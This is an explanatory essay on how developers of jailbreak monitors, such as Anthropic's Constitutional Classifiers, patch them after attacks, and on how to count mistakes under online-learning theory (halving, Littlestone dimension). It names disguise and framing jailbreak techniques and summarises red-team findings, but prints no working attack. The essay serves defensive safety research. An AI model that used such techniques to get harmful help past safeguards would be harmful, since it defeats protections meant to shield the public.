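# What counts as one mistake when jailbreaks come in attack families

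## How a jailbreak filter is updated, and what a mistake bound promises

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model that refuses a direct request for a step in making a chemical weapon sometimes answers when the user disguises the request or frames it in an unusual way. Training has not eliminated jailbreaks, so some developers add a monitor, a separate classifier that judges whether each prompt is harmful or benign and blocks those it labels harmful.

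People in the field also use "jailbreak" for the method behind the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies the word to "prompting strategies". To count attacks, we need separate names for the two. Here, a jailbreak is a single prompt, and a technique is a way of disguising or framing a request that an attacker can apply to many requests. A universal jailbreak, as the industry uses the term, is then a technique that works on most requests in some domain. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes a nonuniversal jailbreak as one that works for only one or a few prompts.

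Anthropic's monitors, called Constitutional Classifiers, are themselves language models, and they check both the user's prompts and the model's answers. To build them, Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic then generates synthetic examples of permitted and prohibited exchanges and trains the classifiers on them. It reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but attackers can still search for the attacks that work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a newer version that was red-teamed (attacked in organized attempts to break it) for more than 1,700 hours. No attack drew answers to all eight test questions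 as detailed as an unprotected model's, though an attack could have drawn one or two such answers.

### The update loop

Suppose a disguised request gets past the monitor and the model answers it. Nobody at the company knows yet. The monitor has to classify each prompt while the user waits, which limits how much computation it can use. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the launch of Claude Opus 4, describes a second set of classifiers that run offline. These are more accurate because they can be slower, and they can find the jailbreak after the model has answered. The company also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks through a bug bounty, and hires vendors to watch public forums and black markets for techniques in circulation. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) puts the bounty at $1,500 to $26,000, with more money for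 techniques that work on more questions.

Once the company has found a jailbreak, it ranks it by severity and starts on a patch, which is one update of the monitor in response to observed attacks. One or two examples are poor training data, so the company generates more through proliferation, a method from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). A language model receives an observed jailbreak, summarizes its strategy, and then writes a new prompt in the same style for a different harmful request. *Rapid Response* makes 1,000 such attempts for each technique. Proliferation deliberately stays close to the observed attack, whereas automated red-teaming, which also uses a model to write attacks, searches for new and diverse ones.

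In the strongest of the five methods that Peng and colleagues tested, the developer then fine-tunes the monitor on the observed jailbreaks, the proliferated ones and a stock of benign prompts. The benign prompts are needed because a monitor could stop every jailbreak by blocking everything. For the same reason, the researchers reset the monitor's threshold, the score above which it blocks a prompt, so that the patched system refuses about as many benign prompts as the old one did.

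The last step is to test the new monitor and put it into service. Anthropic says creating a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, with further delays, sometimes of days, before it goes live. The company's plan allows 1 to 10 days in total for such adjustments. Attacks that reveal a more basic weakness may require a new kind of defense, which takes weeks to months. A patch can also make the monitor flag more harmless questions. In one of Anthropic's tests, the share of harmless advanced biology questions wrongly flagged rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Once the monitor is back in service, the next technique that beats it starts the loop again.

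### Who works this way

Anthropic says that it runs this loop. *Activating ASL3 protections*, the public announcement of the 2025 safeguards, tells readers to expect new jailbreaks and repeated improvements to the defenses. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company reported that it had changed its classifiers repeatedly, partly for robustness and partly to save money. It had fixed every jailbreak it knew of except the most recent, which it was still working on, and the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped. It had also de-emphasized offline monitoring, and the jailbreaks it had learned of came from the bug bounty and outside red-teamers. So detection in 2026 relied more on people who set out to break the monitor than the 2025 description would suggest.

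One round of updating became public later in 2026. Researchers at Amazon reported a way of prompting Claude Fable 5 that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, in one case to supply an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* plays down the danger of what the technique had unlocked, but the company still trained a new classifier to target that behavior. Another update loosened the safeguards. The model had launched with very broad filters, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced a classifier that lets through many more benign requests. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) adds another source of lessons, the real misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

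For other developers, the evidence is an outside description from CNAS, which says that AI developers in general red-team their models to find and patch failures, and pay outside researchers to report exploits. This suggests that the basic loop is similar across the industry. The details above (proliferation, the timings, the order of steps) come from Anthropic and its collaborators, and another company's practice could differ on any of them.

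### The loop as a game

Learning theory has a simple model of this situation called online learning, in which the monitor is the learner. In each round, the monitor receives a prompt, labels it, and then receives the true label and updates. The prompts need not follow any pattern or probability distribution. An attacker who knows exactly how the monitor works may pick them one by one to cause as many wrong labels as possible.

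A mistake is a round in which the monitor's label is wrong. Missed attacks and false alarms count the same, though a developer doesn't weigh them equally. Anthropic's *Fable safeguards jailbreak framework* describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company chooses to block to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. Most of those blocks are mistakes if the true label records whether the request is harmful, but none are if it records whether the developer wants the request blocked. Either definition works in the game, but one has to choose before counting, and under the second a change of company policy changes the true labels.

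A round also occurs only when a monitor is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms. The monitor made no mistakes, in the theory's sense, on those 133 million exchanges because it labelled none of them, whatever they contained.

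If the true labels can be anything, no useful mistake bound can be proved, because an adversary can wait for the monitor's label and declare the opposite every time. The theory therefore assumes that the correct labelling rule belongs to a set of rules called the hypothesis class. Each rule labels every possible prompt as harmful or benign. A sequence of labelled prompts is realizable if at least one rule in the class labels every prompt in it correctly.

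Under the standard definition, given by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, a learner has mistake bound M for a hypothesis class if it makes at most M mistakes on any sequence of examples that some rule in the class labels correctly. M stays the same however long the sequence is, even if it runs to a billion prompts. But the bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. A monitor with one mistake left may make it tomorrow or after ten years without a mistake.

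### Eight rules, at most three mistakes

The halving algorithm is the easiest learner to analyze. It keeps a list of all the rules that have been right so far. When a prompt arrives, it predicts the label that most of those rules give. After it learns the true label, it removes every rule that got the prompt wrong.

For example, a class might contain eight rules that disagree only on three disguised prompts, p, q and r, with one rule for each way of labelling the three as harmful (H) or benign (B). The rule HHB labels p and q harmful and r benign. In this example, the correct rule is HHH, so all three prompts are attacks, and the monitor lets a prompt through when the vote is tied.

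| Round | Prompt | Harmful votes | Benign votes | Monitor's label | True label | Rules left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | p | 4 | 4 | benign | harmful | HHH, HHB, HBH, HBB |
| 2 | q | 2 | 2 | benign | harmful | HHH, HHB |
| 3 | r | 1 | 1 | benign | harmful | HHH |

After the third mistake, only the correct rule is left, so the monitor makes no more mistakes. Ordinary prompts in between don't change which rules remain, because all eight rules classify them correctly.

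The argument works for any finite class of rules. The monitor follows the majority of the remaining rules, or one side of a tie, so when it makes a mistake, at least half of those rules are wrong and are removed. Starting from N rules, at most N/2^M remain after M mistakes. The right rule is never removed, so at least one remains. Hence 1 ≤ N/2^M, so M ≤ log₂(N). The bound is 3 mistakes for eight rules and 19 for a million, after rounding down. Some classes allow a smaller bound, and the Littlestone dimension gives the best bound that any deterministic learner can guarantee.

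The mistake bound is still three if the monitor blocks when the vote is tied. With this tie rule, the monitor will never miss p, q or r, but if the right rule is BBB, it raises three false alarms before it stops making mistakes.

Montasser and colleagues mention a class of rules where the same thing happens on a larger scale. Each prompt is described by n yes/no features, and each rule names some of the features and labels a prompt harmful if it has at least one of them. There are 2^n such rules, so halving makes at most n mistakes. A simpler learner has the same bound and doesn't need to keep a list of rules. It starts by treating every feature as a sign of harm, and whenever it blocks a benign prompt, it clears all of that prompt's features. It never clears a feature that the right rule names, so it never misses an attack. Each false alarm clears at least one feature, so it makes at most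 n false alarms. With 20 features, the class has over a million rules, but this learner makes at most 20 mistakes, all false alarms.

A real monitor does not work like either of these learners. A fine-tuned language model does not keep a list of surviving rules, and training it on today's jailbreak may make it fail on inputs it classified correctly last month. The mistake bound applies to the halving algorithm on a realizable sequence, so a company cannot assume it also applies to a classifier it retrains.

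The proof also does not depend on what p, q and r have in common. They might be three requests disguised with the same technique. They might also come from three unrelated techniques, or from a family, which is a set of related techniques treated as one. The table and the bound would be the same in each case, because the theorem counts rounds with a wrong label, not techniques or families. If one correction settles many later prompts, that is because the rules in the class link the labels of those prompts. The rules in the class of eight above do not, so learning that p is an attack leaves the vote on q exactly even.

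The game models the timing of updates badly. In the game, the true label arrives before the next prompt. At a company, it arrives when somebody finds the jailbreak, and the patch may follow days or weeks later. Until then the monitor stays the same, and anyone who has the technique can keep using it. The theorem assumes a monitor that updates after every round, so thirty missed prompts in that interval would not refute a bound of three. The developer sees one weakness and prepares one patch, which leaves open whether those thirty prompts, if they all use one technique, count as thirty mistakes or one.

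## Prompt, technique or family: three counts of the same attacks

Thirty missed prompts that use the same technique are thirty mistakes if we count prompts, but one if we count techniques. Both counts are valid, but a developer who has proved a limit on one may have proved nothing about the other.

In an invented log covering one month, twelve prompts got past a monitor and led the model behind it to give harmful help. The attackers used four techniques. Two disguise the wording of a request, by putting it into a cipher or a language that is rare in the training data. The other two put the request in a harmless-looking frame, by giving the model a role to play or a story to write. The table sorts the prompts by technique and by the harm the attacker wanted help with.

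| Technique | Family | Cyberattack | Fraud | Chemical weapon | All prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cipher | disguise | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Rare language | disguise | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Role play | framing | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Story | framing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 |

The log therefore contains 12 prompts, 4 techniques and 2 families. It lists only successful attacks. The theory's total also includes false alarms and missed prompts that the model then refused, so it can be higher than 12.

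### What each count measures

The prompt count comes closest to measuring the harm done, since every successful prompt gives somebody one harmful answer. It is still rough, because help with one chemical weapon can do more harm than help with five frauds, and a user who asks the same thing twice learns little the second time.

The technique count estimates how many patches the developer needs, assuming each technique needs its own. The estimate is too high if the patch for ciphers also stops attacks in rare languages, and too low if role play needs more than one patch.

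Counting by family shows what kinds of weakness the monitor has. This monitor is weak against disguised wording and harmless-looking frames. If next month's successful attacks all use role play or stories, only the second weakness remains.

These counts can move in opposite directions. Suppose forty prompts succeed the next month, all of them using role play. The prompt count more than triples, while the technique count drops from 4 to 1 and the family count from 2 to 1. Attackers got much more out of the model, but the developer has only one technique to patch.

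Prompt counts can also be added across logs, unlike counts of techniques or families. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for jailbreaks that ordinary users had written. They found 7,873 prompts in one and 8,981 in the other, or 16,854 in total. After merging duplicates, they had 2,526 techniques, which they call "tactics", from the first collection and 3,903 from the second. Those sum to 6,429, but the pooled collections contained only 5,688 distinct tactics, presumably because some occur in both. So a developer can add twelve monthly prompt counts to get the year's total, but needs the logs themselves to count the year's techniques.

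Readers of published results can easily mistake one count for another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that the research organization FAR.AI ran in July 2026. Of 500 attacks designed with expert guidance, 385 were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, meaning they succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of misuse. The testers built the attacks from 67 building blocks, which allow more than 100 million combinations, and counted each fully specified combination as a separate jailbreak. The experts relied on a small set of effective blocks, so the 385 jailbreaks probably exploit a much smaller number of weaknesses, and a few patches might stop most of the jailbreaks.

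Even prompts can be hard to count. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 students attack a language model and collected 1,364 conversations, with about three adversarial prompts in each. Some attackers spread a request over several innocent-looking turns, so that no single prompt contained it. A developer has to decide whether to count such a success as one mistake or several. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, avoid the problem by sending each prompt in a fresh conversation and scoring the one response.

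### When a single success does great harm

Peng and colleagues, who proposed patching from a few examples, say the method suits low-stakes failures because the developer has time to patch before much harm builds up. They add that rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single answer can directly cause substantial harm.

They name two things that decide which case applies. One is whether an attacker needs a long series of answers from the jailbroken model or only a few. The other is whether people tend to try a jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model repeat a swear word, before using it for anything dangerous. If they do, the developer may find the jailbreak before it does much damage.

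When stakes are low, a bound on mistakes is also a bound on harm. If no missed prompt causes harm worth more than h, then M missed prompts cause at most h × M. For example, if each successful fraud prompt costs its victims at most $500, a monitor that can miss at most twelve such prompts allows at most $6,000 of damage, however long it runs.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar argument about AI systems in *low stakes alignment*. When the inputs change, a system may behave badly for a while, but it will eventually adapt if its developers keep retraining it on the new data. If each decision is low stakes, the total harm done while it adapts is small. He compares the argument to a regret bound, which limits how much worse an online learner does in total than the best fixed rule it could have followed from the start. Standard training methods satisfy such a bound for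 some simple kinds of model, but he says one usually can't prove much of interest about neural networks. The argument is therefore a reason to expect patching to work when stakes are low, but it doesn't guarantee that patching will work for a fine-tuned monitor.

The chemical weapon prompt in the log doesn't meet the condition. The h × M bound still holds for it, but h is enormous, and a monitor with a mistake bound of twelve, or even one, can make this mistake. The developer wants to know how likely it is that no such attack ever succeeds.

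Counting by technique or family makes this harder to see. Without the chemical weapon prompt, the log would have 11 prompts and 3 techniques, but still 2 families, because the six cipher prompts also belong to the disguise family. If the attacker had used a cipher for the chemical weapon request, removing it wouldn't change the technique count either. Only the prompt count changes every time somebody gets harmful help, so the prompt is the right unit when one success can do great harm. A developer can improve on this count by counting prompts on the most serious topics separately.

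The same holds when the harm requires many answers. Suppose an attacker needs forty answers to complete a dangerous project. No single answer is a disaster, and a patch after the tenth might stop the project. But if all forty come through one technique, a technique count would stay at 1 from the first answer to the fortieth.

### A limit on prompts also limits families

The relation between the counts is easy to prove if the families form a partition, meaning that each attack belongs to exactly one family. Number the families from 1 to k, and let m₁ be the number of missed prompts from family 1, m₂ the number from family 2, and so on. Let P be the total number of missed prompts and F the number of families with at least one. Then

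P = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ.

Each family that counts toward F adds at least 1 to this sum, and every other family adds 0. Hence F ≤ P.

So an upper bound on prompts is also an upper bound on families. If a monitor makes at most 19 mistakes of any kind, it misses at most 19 attacks, and these come from at most 19 families. This holds however the families are drawn, as long as they don't overlap. If each prompt also uses one technique and each technique belongs to one family, the same reasoning puts the number of techniques, T, in between, so F ≤ T ≤ P. In the log, this is 2 ≤ 4 ≤ 12.

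A limit on the number of families that cause mistakes, F, does not limit the number of missed prompts, P. Suppose a theorem shows that at most two families will ever cause a mistake. Attackers could still get a million cipher prompts past the monitor, and then F is 1 and P is a million. To limit P, the developer also needs a limit on the missed prompts within each family. If no family causes more than c of them, then P ≤ c × F. The larger of the two families in the log has 7 missed prompts, so the formula gives a limit of 7 × 2 = 14, and the true total is 12.

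A real monitor may have no such c. If attackers use a new technique to get fifty prompts a day past the monitor and the patch takes ten days, the family causes 500 errors before the patch arrives. If the patched monitor still misses 1% of the family's prompts, about ten of every thousand further attempts get through, for as long as attackers keep trying. A fixed limit per family therefore requires both a limit on how many attacks arrive before the patch and a patch that eventually stops the family completely.

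Lower bounds carry over in the opposite direction, from families to prompts. An attacker who can force mistakes in five families can force mistakes on at least five prompts, but five such prompts may all come from one family. The Littlestone dimension counts the rounds in which an adversary can force a mistake, so a high value doesn't show that a monitor has many kinds of weakness.

### Prompts that combine techniques

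The proof requires every prompt to belong to exactly one family, but real jailbreaks often belong to more. When Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4 to list the tactics in their 16,854 prompts, they got 105,438 mentions, an average of 6.26 per prompt. For their training data, they wrote attacks that each combined two to seven randomly chosen tactics.

Combinations can also include techniques from different families. Giarrusso and colleagues sorted techniques into seven families and labelled most of their conversations with more than one technique. Only 185 conversations succeeded, but the successes listed under the seven families add up to 311.

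When families overlap, the family count F can be larger than the prompt count P. For example, one prompt that hides a cipher inside a role play adds 1 to P and 2 to F. If no prompt belongs to more than s families, each prompt adds at most s to F, so F ≤ s × P. With s = 3, a bound of 19 prompts allows up to 57 families.

Some taxonomies have a rule for placing an attack that fits several categories in just one. Maple and colleagues assign each attack to its dominant mechanism. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has three groups of attacks and a fourth for "mixed attacks", which combine techniques from at least two of the others.

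How an analyst classifies prompts that combine techniques affects the counts. Suppose all three role-play prompts in the log also use a cipher. If the analyst considers role play dominant, the log still has four techniques and two families. If the analyst considers the cipher dominant, role play drops out and three techniques remain. With a class for mixed attacks, the log has three families: disguise, framing and mixed.

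Both rules lose information. Choosing the dominant mechanism takes judgment, and the label drops the other techniques even if one of them got the prompt past the monitor. The mixed class could hold most of the log if prompts typically contain six tactics from different groups. The developer could instead treat every combination as a separate class, but four techniques already allow fifteen combinations. It may be best to keep all the labels on each prompt for diagnosis, and to use a one-label rule, chosen in advance, only for the counts that go into an inequality. The full labels would also help developers follow Timm and colleagues' advice to extend safeguards to combinations of common attacks, because a log that records one technique per prompt doesn't show which combinations get through.

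### Borders drawn by name or by harm

Attacks can be divided into families in at least four ways. Grouping the same twelve prompts by the technique's name gives two families, and grouping them by the harm requested gives three. Grouping them by similarity between prompts gives none, and grouping them by which prompts one patch fixes gives anywhere from one to twelve.

The simplest way to group techniques into families is by name. The developer looks up each technique in a published taxonomy. Giarrusso and colleagues list seven families. Maple and colleagues list four, divided into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, has three categories.

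The seven-family and three-category schemes happen to group the attacks in the log the same way. Both put ciphers with rare languages, and role play with fictional frames. They differ on other attacks. *BELLS-O* has a single category for attacks that plant examples in the prompt and attacks that distract or persuade the model, while Giarrusso and colleagues split these into three families: data poisoning, cognitive overload and persuasion. A monitor that failed against all three would have one kind of weakness under the three-category scheme and three under the seven-family scheme.

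Translating one scheme into another is also hard. *SoK* (2026) proposes its own classification of attacks and tries to map the seven families onto it. Goal-conflicting attacks, which set the model's instructions against its safety training, divide between two of its families. Prompts embedded in code comments or images fall partly outside its scheme. The longer version of *WildTeaming at Scale* also notes that tactics with drastically different names may have the same definition. A family count based on names therefore means little unless the developer also says which taxonomy it used. The advantage of counting by family is that the taxonomy exists before the patch does.

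Grouping the attacks in the log by the harm requested gives three families: cyberattack, fraud and chemical weapon. This is often the wrong division for counting weaknesses in a monitor. Maple and colleagues explain that hazards and attack mechanisms are independent dimensions, since attackers can use one mechanism for every harmful purpose and many mechanisms for the same purpose. The cipher prompts fall into two harm families, though one patch might fix them all. The fraud family contains three techniques, which might need three patches.

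But where a monitor fails can also depend on the harm. Timm and colleagues compared two versions of Grok on the same kinds of attack. With expert guidance, they found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, while the newer version did no better in any of the other four domains. The improvement was specific to a type of harm rather than a technique. Sometimes a monitor fails because it hasn't learned the harm itself. A bank's monitor, for example, might let through plainly worded requests for help with illegal gambling because nobody trained it on that topic, and it is natural to group such failures by topic. Grouping by harm also separates high-stakes failures from low-stakes ones, which grouping by technique doesn't.

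### Borders drawn by similarity

The developer can also let an algorithm group the prompts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for doing this in SESG, a system that updates the security company Sangfor's monitor. SESG uses the rule to find kinds of harmful content that the monitor has never learned.

SESG first converts each conversation x into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that conversations with similar meanings get similar lists. It then finds the ten training examples closest to x and computes a novelty score:

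s(x) = average over the ten neighbours of (1 − cosine similarity to x).

Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1, so a near copy of the training data scores close to 0. If the ten similarities average 0.8, the score is 0.2.

SESG scores every training example against the rest of the training set and sets the cutoff for a high score at the 99th percentile. It then clusters the new conversations that score above the cutoff. Once a cluster has at least thirty members, human reviewers decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

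The human step is necessary because the cut is set so that about 1% of the training examples lie above it. If new traffic looked just like the training data, roughly 100 of every 10,000 conversations would still lie above it, with nothing new in them.

This rule leaves less to the analyst than named families do, because the cut is calculated from the data. But the result also depends on timing and traffic. The system recalculates the cut from the enlarged training set after each update, so a conversation that is novel in April may not be novel in June. A topic with 29 conversations doesn't reach review, and one more conversation can make it a candidate family. The invented log has only twelve prompts, so it would produce no families. The chemical weapon prompt would be a cluster of one, and the rule would never flag it. A minimum of thirty is reasonable for low-stakes failures, but it is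 useless when even one success would be a disaster.

Sangfor doesn't use the rule for new jailbreak techniques. Ming and colleagues say these are too varied for reliable automatic detection, so the company's security team collects them by hand from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums. This suggests a limit to using clustering to define attack families. An embedding mostly captures what a text is about, so clustering may group prompts by topic when the developer wants them grouped by technique.

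Similarity cutoffs already affect published results. Jiang and colleagues compared their own attack method with two others, PAIR and AutoDAN, on the language model Vicuna. The methods found at least one successful attack for 93.1%, 94.3% and 89.3% of requests, respectively. The researchers then scored each method on finding one, two, and up to five distinct successes in thirty tries, counting two attacks as distinct if their similarity was below 0.75. The five rates averaged 88.1%, 59.5% and 19.4%. AutoDAN rarely found a second attack that differed enough from its first. A higher cutoff would count more of its attacks as distinct, so its score would rise or stay the same.

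### Borders drawn by the patch

For a developer who wants to know how much work lies ahead, putting two prompts in the same family if one patch fixes both seems natural. Software security has a precedent in the CVE Program, which assigns identification numbers to publicly known software flaws and so needs a rule for when two reports describe the same flaw. MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules* warn against giving several numbers to one flaw and against treating several flaws as one. A draft of the CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016) proposed counting "independently fixable" vulnerabilities instead of going by type. According to Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, products that are vulnerable because they share faulty code now share one number.

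The analogy is useful but imperfect, because a fine-tuned monitor has no line of code that the cipher prompts exploit. An engineer can often find out whether two products share code before anyone writes a fix, but a monitor's developer learns which prompts belong together only by retraining it and testing. The grouping also depends on how the monitor is retrained. Peng and colleagues found that their strongest method stopped far more attacks when they generated more training prompts from the same observed examples. Two developers who saw the same attack could therefore end up with different families because one generated more data.

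A worse problem appears when the developer uses these families to judge the patch, because the monitor makes one mistake per family whether the patch is good or bad. Suppose the six cipher prompts arrive one at a time, and the developer patches after each success. A good patch after the first prompt stops the other five, so the six prompts are by definition one family, with one mistake. If each patch is bad and stops only exact copies of the prompt it was trained on, all six prompts get through. But each patch has then fixed only one prompt, so the six prompts count as six families, with one mistake in each.

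Both monitors make one mistake per family, as any monitor would, because the definition puts a prompt in a new family whenever the old patch fails to stop it. This result is therefore not evidence that patches generalize. Only the number of families is informative, and it is 1 for the good patch and 6 for the bad one. That number is worth reporting, but it counts patches, and in the bad case it equals the number of prompts.

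### Fixing the borders before the patch

The remedy is for the developer, before training the patch, to list the techniques and families, state the rule for prompts that combine them, and set aside some prompts from each technique to keep out of training. After the patch, the developer runs the set-aside prompts to test the claim that each family is one mistake. If three of fifty set-aside role-play prompts still get through, the claim has failed for role play.

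Sangfor does this in production. Its security team describes each new threat and collects at least thirty examples before the system generates any training data. Ming and colleagues then test the updated monitor mainly on other prompts from real traffic, excluding those examples. Nobody has moved the border to fit the result, although it may still be poorly drawn.

Even a fixed border between groups is a choice, so the developer should report both a narrow and a wide one. Grouping the log by technique, the narrow border, gives four groups of at most six prompts each. Grouping it by family, the wide border, gives two groups of at most seven. Peng and colleagues' benchmark has a comparable pair for each of its six attack strategies: one set of test prompts of the kind the developer had observed, and another that used a modified form of the strategy. For the cipher strategy, the second set used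 a different code.

Reporting both also makes it harder for a developer to pick whichever grouping looks better. Broad groups keep the number of weaknesses small, while narrow groups make it easier to claim that each patch fixed its whole group. The rules for software flaws favor narrow groups. According to Semgrep, two products should get separate numbers when it is uncertain whether they share the faulty code. A developer who applied that default to jailbreaks would count more weaknesses, but each patch would have an easier test to pass. Suppose the patch for role play stops every set-aside role-play prompt and none of the stories. Then role play can count as one mistake but the framing family cannot, and a reader needs both results to see that.

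## Bounds that count single prompts

The halving algorithm's limit of log₂(N) mistakes doesn't depend on how anyone groups attacks into families, but it is often higher than necessary. Suppose a developer knows that exactly one of a million prompts is harmful, but not which one. The class has a million rules, one for each prompt, so the halving bound is 19. Yet a monitor that labels every prompt benign until its first mistake makes only that one mistake, because the correction reveals the harmful prompt. Littlestone (1988) gives a class of this kind as an example in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, then finds the exact limit for every finite class.

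### Mistake trees

Littlestone writes the adversary's plan as a tree. Each node holds a prompt and has two branches, one for the true label "harmful" and one for "benign". The adversary sends the prompt at the top, waits for the monitor's label, and declares the opposite label correct. It then follows the branch for that label to the next prompt and repeats the process, so the monitor makes one mistake at every level.

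Some rule in the class has to agree with all the labels the adversary declares, so every path from the top of the tree to the bottom must fit at least one rule. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that meets this condition and has paths of equal length.

Suppose prompts a, b and c ask about the same dangerous topic in increasing detail. The right rule blocks everything above some level of detail, but the monitor isn't given that level. The four possible rules are to block nothing, only c, b and c, or all three.

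The adversary puts b at the top of the tree. If b is harmful, c must be harmful too and only a is in doubt, so a goes under the "harmful" branch. If b is benign, so is a, and c goes under the "benign" branch. The tree has four paths of length two, and each fits one rule. If the monitor labels b benign and then a harmful, the adversary declares both labels wrong, and the rule "block b and c" fits both declarations.

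A third level would need eight paths with a different rule for each, but the class has only four rules, so its dimension is 2. In the earlier class of eight rules, the adversary can ask about p, q and r in turn regardless of the previous answers, so that class has dimension 3.

The argument covers only deterministic monitors, because the adversary must know the monitor's label in advance. For learners that choose labels partly at random, *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) defines a separate dimension that gives the best possible limit on the expected number of mistakes.

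### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

Like halving, Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm keeps a list of the surviving rules and splits it by the label each rule gives the new prompt. But it predicts the label given by the group with the larger Littlestone dimension, even if that group has fewer rules.

One of Littlestone's examples, a class of nine rules, shows why this can help. Five of the rules each label a different single prompt harmful. The other four all label another prompt, s, harmful, and together they cover every way of labelling two further prompts, t and v. When s arrives, five rules label it benign and four label it harmful, so halving labels it benign. If this is wrong, the four remaining rules still allow every labelling of t and v, so the adversary can force two more mistakes, for a total of three. The Standard Optimal Algorithm labels s harmful, because the group of four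 has dimension 2 and the group of five has dimension 1. If this is wrong, it can make only one more mistake, and it never makes more than two in total on this class.

The proof that the algorithm never makes more mistakes than the dimension is short. Suppose the remaining rules have dimension d when a prompt x arrives. The "harmful" and "benign" groups can't both have dimension d. If they did, each would have a tree of depth d, and placing x above the two trees would make a tree of depth d + 1 for the remaining rules, contradicting their dimension of d.

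So at least one group has a dimension below d. The algorithm predicts the label from the group with the larger dimension, and when that prediction is wrong, only the rules in the other group remain. Their dimension is at most d − 1, so every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one. At dimension 0, the remaining rules agree on every prompt, since any disagreement would make a tree of depth one. The right rule is among them, so the algorithm makes no more mistakes.

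The algorithm therefore makes at most d mistakes when it starts from dimension d. An adversary with a tree of depth d can force any deterministic learner to make d mistakes, so no such learner can guarantee fewer.

### A learner facing a real attacker

In Littlestone's game the adversary may send any prompt. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies an attacker who must start from a given input and change it. The paper is about classifiers in general, but its model applies to a jailbreak monitor if the given input is a plainly stated request and the changed input is a disguised prompt.

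Each round begins with a request drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The attacker sees the request, its true label and the current monitor, then disguises the request using any form in the request's perturbation set, which contains every form the attacker is allowed to use. The monitor receives only the disguised prompt, labels it, then receives the true label and updates. The attack succeeds if the monitor's label was wrong, so getting a harmless request blocked also counts as a success.

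Most earlier work on robust classifiers required the developer to specify the perturbation set in advance. Here the monitor never receives that set, and the attacker may overlook disguises that would have worked. The model does assume a strong form of realizability, in which at least one rule in the hypothesis class correctly labels every allowed form of every request. Montasser and colleagues suggest that the model suits classifiers run in the cloud, if the developer can detect attacks afterwards. A jailbreak monitor fits this description, except that its updates arrive late.

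By their Theorem 8, the number of successful attacks on a learner is at most its mistake bound, for any perturbation set, any attacker and any distribution of requests. In the proof, the disguised prompts are listed in the order the monitor received them, each with its true label. This sequence is realizable because, by assumption, some rule in the class labels every prompt correctly. A mistake bound of M holds for every realizable sequence, including one chosen by an adversary, so the monitor mislabels at most M of these prompts. The successful attacks are exactly the prompts it mislabels. For the Standard Optimal Algorithm, M is the Littlestone dimension.

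The proof doesn't use the notion of a family, and the limit holds even if attackers invent new techniques halfway through. The limit also doesn't depend on the number of possible disguises, though that number matters for some other methods. In 2020, Montasser and colleagues studied how to build a robust classifier by repeatedly calling an ordinary learning algorithm. If that algorithm has guarantees only for randomly drawn examples, the number of calls may have to grow with the logarithm of the number of allowed disguises. With an online learner and a source of mislabelled examples, the number of calls doesn't grow with the number of disguises.

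However, more disguises can make realizability harder to satisfy. Suppose a class contains only rules that look for certain English words. Once attackers start using ciphers, the class may have no rule that labels every prompt correctly, in which case the theorem no longer applies. The developer can switch to a larger class that includes rules for ciphers, but that class may have a much higher dimension, which would raise the limit.

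### How many successes an attacker can force

The other half of the result is a lower bound, which Montasser and colleagues illustrate with thresholds. With n prompts ordered from most to least dangerous, rule i labels the first i prompts harmful. The monitor has to find where the harmful prompts end. It can use binary search, testing the middle of the remaining range each time, and it makes at most log₂(n) mistakes, rounded down.

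Theorem 9 shows that no learner can do much better. In the proof, only two requests occur, the first and last prompts in the list. The attacker can turn the first into any prompt on the harmful side of the boundary and the last into any prompt on the benign side. Even if the monitor knows both requests and how often each occurs, it still has to find the boundary, which has n − 1 possible positions. On average, at least a quarter of the remaining positions are still possible after each attack. The attacker can therefore succeed at least log₄(n − 1) times, which is half of log₂(n − 1).

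With n = 1,025 prompts, the lower bound is 5 successes and the upper bound is 10. Both bounds grow in proportion to log₂(n), so a number of successes on that order is unavoidable.

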